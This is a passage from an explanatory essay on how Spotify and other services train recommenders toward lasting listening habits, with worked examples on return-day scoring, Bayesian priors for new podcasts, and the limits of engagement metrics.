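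The Taste Profile gives her only limited control. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), her notes influence the recommendations on her home screen, usually within a few hours, but she can't set rules such as "never show". A note that she has moved on from last autumn's songs might therefore change her home screen recommendations but not her breakfast playlist.

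A log can also fail to show what a listener objects to. Spotify's DJ feature mixes songs with spoken commentary by an AI voice. If someone keeps turning it off, the log doesn't show whether she dislikes the songs or the talking. Washenko (2026) reports in *Spotify adds new voices for its AI DJ* that since November listeners have been able to hear a DJ mix without the commentary, so those who dislike only the talking can now keep the songs.

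Written requests avoid the selection bias of surveys as long as the service uses each request only for the person who wrote it. Few people write requests, and those who do are unusual, so treating their requests as a guide to what everyone wants would reintroduce the bias. People may also skip music they asked for, and the service then has to decide whether to trust the request or the skip. This is another case of the conflict between considered preference and impulse.

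Spotify says that these tools put listeners in charge and make the right music easier to find. In its posts about the genre buttons, Prompted Playlist and DJ requests, it doesn't report whether people who received them became more satisfied. The closest evidence is for the older button that excludes a playlist from the taste profile, and it concerns how much people listened.

Measuring satisfaction would take a very large test. The service would have to offer a tool to a random group and survey everyone in it, including those who never used it, because people who bother to write notes may be unusually keen or unusually annoyed. Suppose a tenth of the group use the tool and it raises the share of them who are satisfied by 5 points. Across the whole group, the increase is only 0.5 points. If about half of all listeners are satisfied, the standard formula requires

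16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² = 160,000

answers from each group. With a 2 percent response rate, the service would have to survey 8 million people in each. It could manage with far fewer by paying for answers, or by encouraging more of the group to try the tool.

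## Does aiming at lasting listening habits close the gap?

Few people answer surveys, so a service might prefer to keep learning from behaviour but choose behaviour that is better evidence of what listeners value. Repeat listening may be better evidence than a first listen, because an attractive cover can lead someone to try a podcast once but probably won't bring them back a tenth time.

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a Spotify system that recommends podcasts on this principle. They hypothesise that much of the lasting benefit of recommendations comes from helping people form a habit with one particular thing, such as a podcast, a creator's work or a playlist. They tested this only on podcasts.

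### One plus the return days

Spotify's older system ranked unfamiliar podcasts by the chance that a listener would try each one if she saw it. The newer system multiplies that chance by a forecast of what happens next:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

A return day is any of the following 59 days on which she plays the show again. The 1 stands for the day of the first listen, so the score is the expected number of days on which she will play the show if Spotify recommends it.

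| | Chance of a first listen | Expected return days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A | 10% | 2 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 |
| Show B | 6% | 9 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 |

The older system would recommend show A, and the newer one recommends show B. Over 1,000 recommendations, B brings 40 fewer first listens than A but 300 more days of listening.

Spotify already had a model for the chance of a first listen. To forecast return days, the researchers took people who had discovered a show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier and counted how often they came back. For each show, they then fitted a formula that links this count to a listener's tastes, so the forecast for a show can differ between listeners.

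The score attributes the first listen entirely to the recommendation, which is nearly right for unfamiliar shows. When Spotify withheld podcast recommendations from a random group, those people were roughly a tenth as likely to discover the shows it had picked for them.

### A banner and a shelf

Maystre and colleagues first tried the score on a banner near the top of Spotify's home screen. Editors in each of twelve markets chose 3 to 74 shows exclusive to Spotify, and each user received one recommendation during a single week. All the scoring methods tested produced the same recommendation for 37 percent of users, so the results cover only the other 63 percent.

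The new score led to fewer first listens than the older ranking, so a team that judged the banner by first listens would have rejected it. Over 60 days, however, people spent 81 percent more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32 percent more days. The median number of minutes also rose by more than 80 percent, so a few devoted fans don't explain the result.

Minutes rose much more than days, so people listened for about 37 percent longer on each day they played the show (1.81 / 1.32 ≈ 1.37). Since the score counts only days, some of the extra minutes may reflect longer episodes.

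The larger test lasted nine weeks and reordered a row called "Shows you might like", with tens of thousands of shows to choose from. In the eighth week, total podcast minutes were 1.7 percent higher than with the older ranking. The number of people who made a lasting discovery rose by 5.4 percent. A discovery counted as lasting if the person listened to the new show for at least two hours, spread over at least three days, within six weeks.

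The gap between 81 percent and 1.7 percent comes mostly from what each test counted. The banner figure covers one show per person, and only for people whose recommendation changed. The shelf figure covers every podcast minute on Spotify, including shows people had followed for years or found by searching. If someone listens to podcasts for 300 minutes a week and spends six of those minutes on shows she found on the shelf, raising the six minutes by 81 percent adds 4.9 minutes, or 1.6 percent of the total.

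Unlike the banner test, the shelf test also doesn't count an hour with a new show as a gain if it replaces an hour with an old one. So 1.7 percent is the better guide to what Spotify gained, although it doesn't account for any music listening that people gave up to hear more podcasts.

The benefit took many weeks to appear in full, as people discovered shows and kept returning to them. A two-week test would have missed much of it.

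### Which recommendation deserves the credit?

A more obvious target would be everything a listener plays over the next two months, but that total is a noisy measure of any one recommendation's effect. Maystre and colleagues compare this effect to that of one unhealthy meal on a lifetime's health.

Using data from the banner test, they couldn't tell the new ranking from the old one by each person's total podcast minutes, even with 2.56 million recommendations. The standard error was more than 350 times as large as with their own method. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching their method's precision would take more than 120,000 times as much data.

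Pinterest's engineers make a similar compromise. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal goal as whether a user returns and stays active within a set time, then substitutes "proxy downstream rewards" calculated from what users do after a recommendation.

Counting only returns to the recommended show removes most of the noise, but it also ignores every effect on other listening. Suppose a new show brings ten return days, and on eight of them the listener would otherwise have played an old favourite. The score is ten days, although the show added only two days of podcast listening. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation can displace other listening, encourage more of it, or annoy someone into closing the app, but they leave these effects out of their method for simplicity. The rise in total podcast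 minutes on the shelf suggests that displacement didn't cancel the gains.

Several recommendations can also contribute to one habit. A banner may introduce a listener to a show, and the home screen may then remind them about each new episode. The score counts all of the listener's return days toward the banner, though some of them depend on the reminders. If another team at Spotify removed the reminders, the same banner would lead to fewer return days.

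The method also needs a form of the surrogacy condition, because it assumes that once someone has tried a show, how she found it doesn't affect how often she returns. The evidence for this is good, since forecasts learned from discoveries across the app, including searches, closely matched what people did after finding a show on the banner.

### Learning before the 60 days are up

A podcast released last week has no listeners with a 60-day record, so Maystre and colleagues' system gave new shows a standard forecast regardless of quality. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) set out to shorten that 60-day wait.

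Their method starts with older shows, which reveal how many return days are typical, how much shows differ, and how closely early returns predict later ones. This gives a starting estimate for a new show, called a *prior*. Each day's listening then updates the estimate by Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the update is a weighted average:

estimate = (prior / *V*₁ + evidence / *V*₂) / (1 / *V*₁ + 1 / *V*₂)

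*V*₁ is the variance of return days between shows, and *V*₂ is the error variance of the new evidence. Noisy evidence has a large *V*₂, so it moves the estimate only a little.

In the Spotify data that Zhang and colleagues used, 8.77 million discoveries led to 26 million days of listening. That is about three days each, or two return days after the first. Suppose a new show starts with a prior of 2 and a *V*₁ of 1:

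- After ten days, its few listeners are coming back at a rate that points to 5 return days, with an error variance of 1. The estimate is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5.
- After thirty days, a larger group points to 4.5, with an error variance of 0.25. The estimate is (2 + 18) / 5 = 4.

The second calculation starts from 2 again because the thirty days of evidence include the first ten. The full method uses all 60 daily signals together and accounts for the correlations between them.

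Zhang and colleagues ran simulations using real listening records for 200 shows. They measured how much listening each algorithm lost by not always recommending the best show. An algorithm that learned only from whether people returned the next day did badly throughout. One that waited for complete results did about as badly until day 60, when the first of those results arrived. The algorithm that used every early signal did almost as well as a hypothetical one that knew the complete results immediately.

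That success depended on the prior. When the researchers replaced it with an uninformative one, the program did no better than waiting. The method therefore works to the extent that new shows resemble old ones, and it could misjudge an unusual format for some time.

Spotify then ran a two-month test on the podcast shelf, comparing the method with the system that waits 60 days. The table shows the change per recommendation displayed.

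| Measure | All shows | Recently released shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | slightly lower | nearly +30% |
| Days of listening over 60 days | +7% | more than +50% |
| Return days | more than +10% | more than +50% |
| Minutes over 60 days | more than +10% | more than +50% |

The number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gains came from choosing different shows. Among new releases, the program moved recommendations away from shows that people tended to drop and towards those they kept playing.

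These are large effects, but like the banner results they cover only listening that began with a recommendation. They also don't test the full method. A bandit program normally makes a point of trying shows whose estimates are uncertain, but the live version just ranked shows by its current best estimate, so a good podcast could still stop being recommended after an unlucky start.

### What a return day leaves out

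Return days still measure engagement. As in the two-selves model, a return is better evidence of benefit than an extra minute of listening only if the listener actually decides to come back. The listener who starts the same stale playlist every morning out of habit gives it the maximum of 59 return days.

The score counts each day once, however long the listening lasts. This is a useful safeguard, because eight hours of rain sounds add no more than one short episode. But a person who plays rain sounds every night still produces 59 return days, so the score would probably have favoured the white noise podcasts that Spotify once promoted by accident.

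Return days also depend on how often a show comes out. Of the three invented podcasts below, the listener values the documentary most and the news bulletin least.

| Podcast | Return days within 60 days | Return days within a year |
|---|---|---|
| A six-part documentary that she finishes in two days | 1 | 1 |
| A weekly series that she follows all year | 8 | 52 |
| A daily news bulletin that she half listens to for 30 days, then drops | 29 | 29 |

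If she is equally likely to try each of the three, the bulletin scores highest. With a one-year horizon, the weekly series would score highest. The documentary comes last either way, because counting days, like counting plays, doesn't measure how strongly she feels about a programme.

Maystre and colleagues say they chose 60 days because it is long enough to reveal a habit and short enough to measure in an experiment. That is sensible, but a habit that lasts for years looks the same as one that ends on day 61. On Pandora, the effects of extra advertising took more than a year to level off, so effects in audio can outlast a 60-day window. A longer window would capture more of them, but it would require older data and longer tests.

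Podcasters could also exploit the score. A podcaster who cuts a weekly 50-minute episode into five daily ten-minute episodes might raise a loyal listener's return days from 8 to about 40 without recording anything new. Neither paper reports this happening.

### From podcasts to playlists

A podcast listener usually has to choose the next episode, whereas a song in a personalised playlist comes back because the service puts it there. If a recommender scored songs by return days, the scores would partly reflect its own decisions. The autumn favourites that keep turning up at breakfast, for example, would be credited with a return day each time they played. The *Sona Technical Report* describes listening on Yandex Music as largely passive, with repeats the norm, so the problem would be common.

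A service could count only the days on which a listener looks for a song herself. This count would be much stronger evidence, but it would miss people who are happy to let the service choose.

Treating the whole playlist as the item works better, because she does have to start it. The simple score still fails for a playlist she already uses, since she would probably return to it anyway. Maystre and colleagues have a fuller formula for familiar items:

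value = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 + *R*₁ − *R*₀)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances that she listens today with and without the recommendation. *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the later return days to expect if she does and doesn't listen today. Compare her breakfast playlist with one she has never tried:

| | Breakfast playlist | Unfamiliar playlist |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ and *p*₀ | 95% and 93% | 10% and 0% |
| *R*₁ and *R*₀ | 50 and 49 | 5 and 0 |
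| Simple score | 0.95 × 51 ≈ 48 | 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Value from the fuller formula | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 |

A system using the simple score would recommend the breakfast playlist every day. The fuller formula ranks the unfamiliar playlist higher, because recommending one she already plays out of habit changes almost nothing.

In theory, this is an improvement for anyone in her position. Maystre and colleagues applied the formula to past data on three podcasts and found that recommendations often made the most difference to people who had listened little recently. They had no A/B test results for familiar items. The formula also only helps to choose between playlists, so it can't identify which of the 30 songs on a playlist have gone stale.

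### Long-term goals in recent music tests

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a music playlist recommender on whether listeners return over several weeks and then measured the result with listeners. Even Spotify continued to use short-term targets after the podcast work. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, deployed by Spotify in March 2025, that decides how to mix music and podcasts on the home screen. The system learns from a reward of 1 if the user streams something from the recommended rows and 0 otherwise. The researchers write that this reward "focuses on short-term engagement", and they leave long-term satisfaction to future work. In a live test, the system raised total minutes by 1.28 percent.

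In other work, "long-term" can mean a single listening session. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music recommender to maximise its total reward over one session. A like earns 1 point and a completed track earns 0.1, and a reward ten tracks ahead counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. This could improve the flow of a playlist, but a track still earns 0.1 when the listener just doesn't bother to skip it. They evaluated the recommender only on past data and with a simulated listener.

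*Climber-Pilot* (2026) describes NetEase Cloud Music's test of a model designed to be less short-sighted. The main training method raised the like rate by 2.0 percent over two weeks, and further tuning brought the gain to 4.2 percent. The paper concludes that the model captures long-term interests, but two weeks of likes can't establish that.

In *Melo*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) report a test on the same service in which giving people a tool for requesting playlists in their own words raised the main playlist retention measure by more than 2 percentage points over a month. The test measured retention but did not use it as a training target. The paper doesn't define the measure precisely, and some of the gain may be due to the tool's novelty.

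In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for taking a longer view in music recommendation. They argue that a recommender that predicts replays perfectly will eventually fail even at that, because the listener's range stops growing and engagement levels off or falls. They tested six ways of promoting new releases and unfamiliar music on YouTube Music's home page. Boosting items the model was uncertain about helped new releases most, but somewhat reduced engagement or diversity. Each test lasted two weeks, and the researchers warn that short tests don't fully capture the later effects of showing people new music. Their argument about longer-term effects on listeners therefore remains untested.

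Pinterest's experience suggests that training a recommender on whether people return to items later is practical at scale. For *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), engineers trained a model on whether people went back to images they had saved, then tested it for two months with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent, with a larger gain for visits within a week than for visits on the same day. A music service could do the same with saved songs, which people often forget. But the engineers trained the model to predict these revisits, so the gain isn't independent evidence that people were glad to have gone back.
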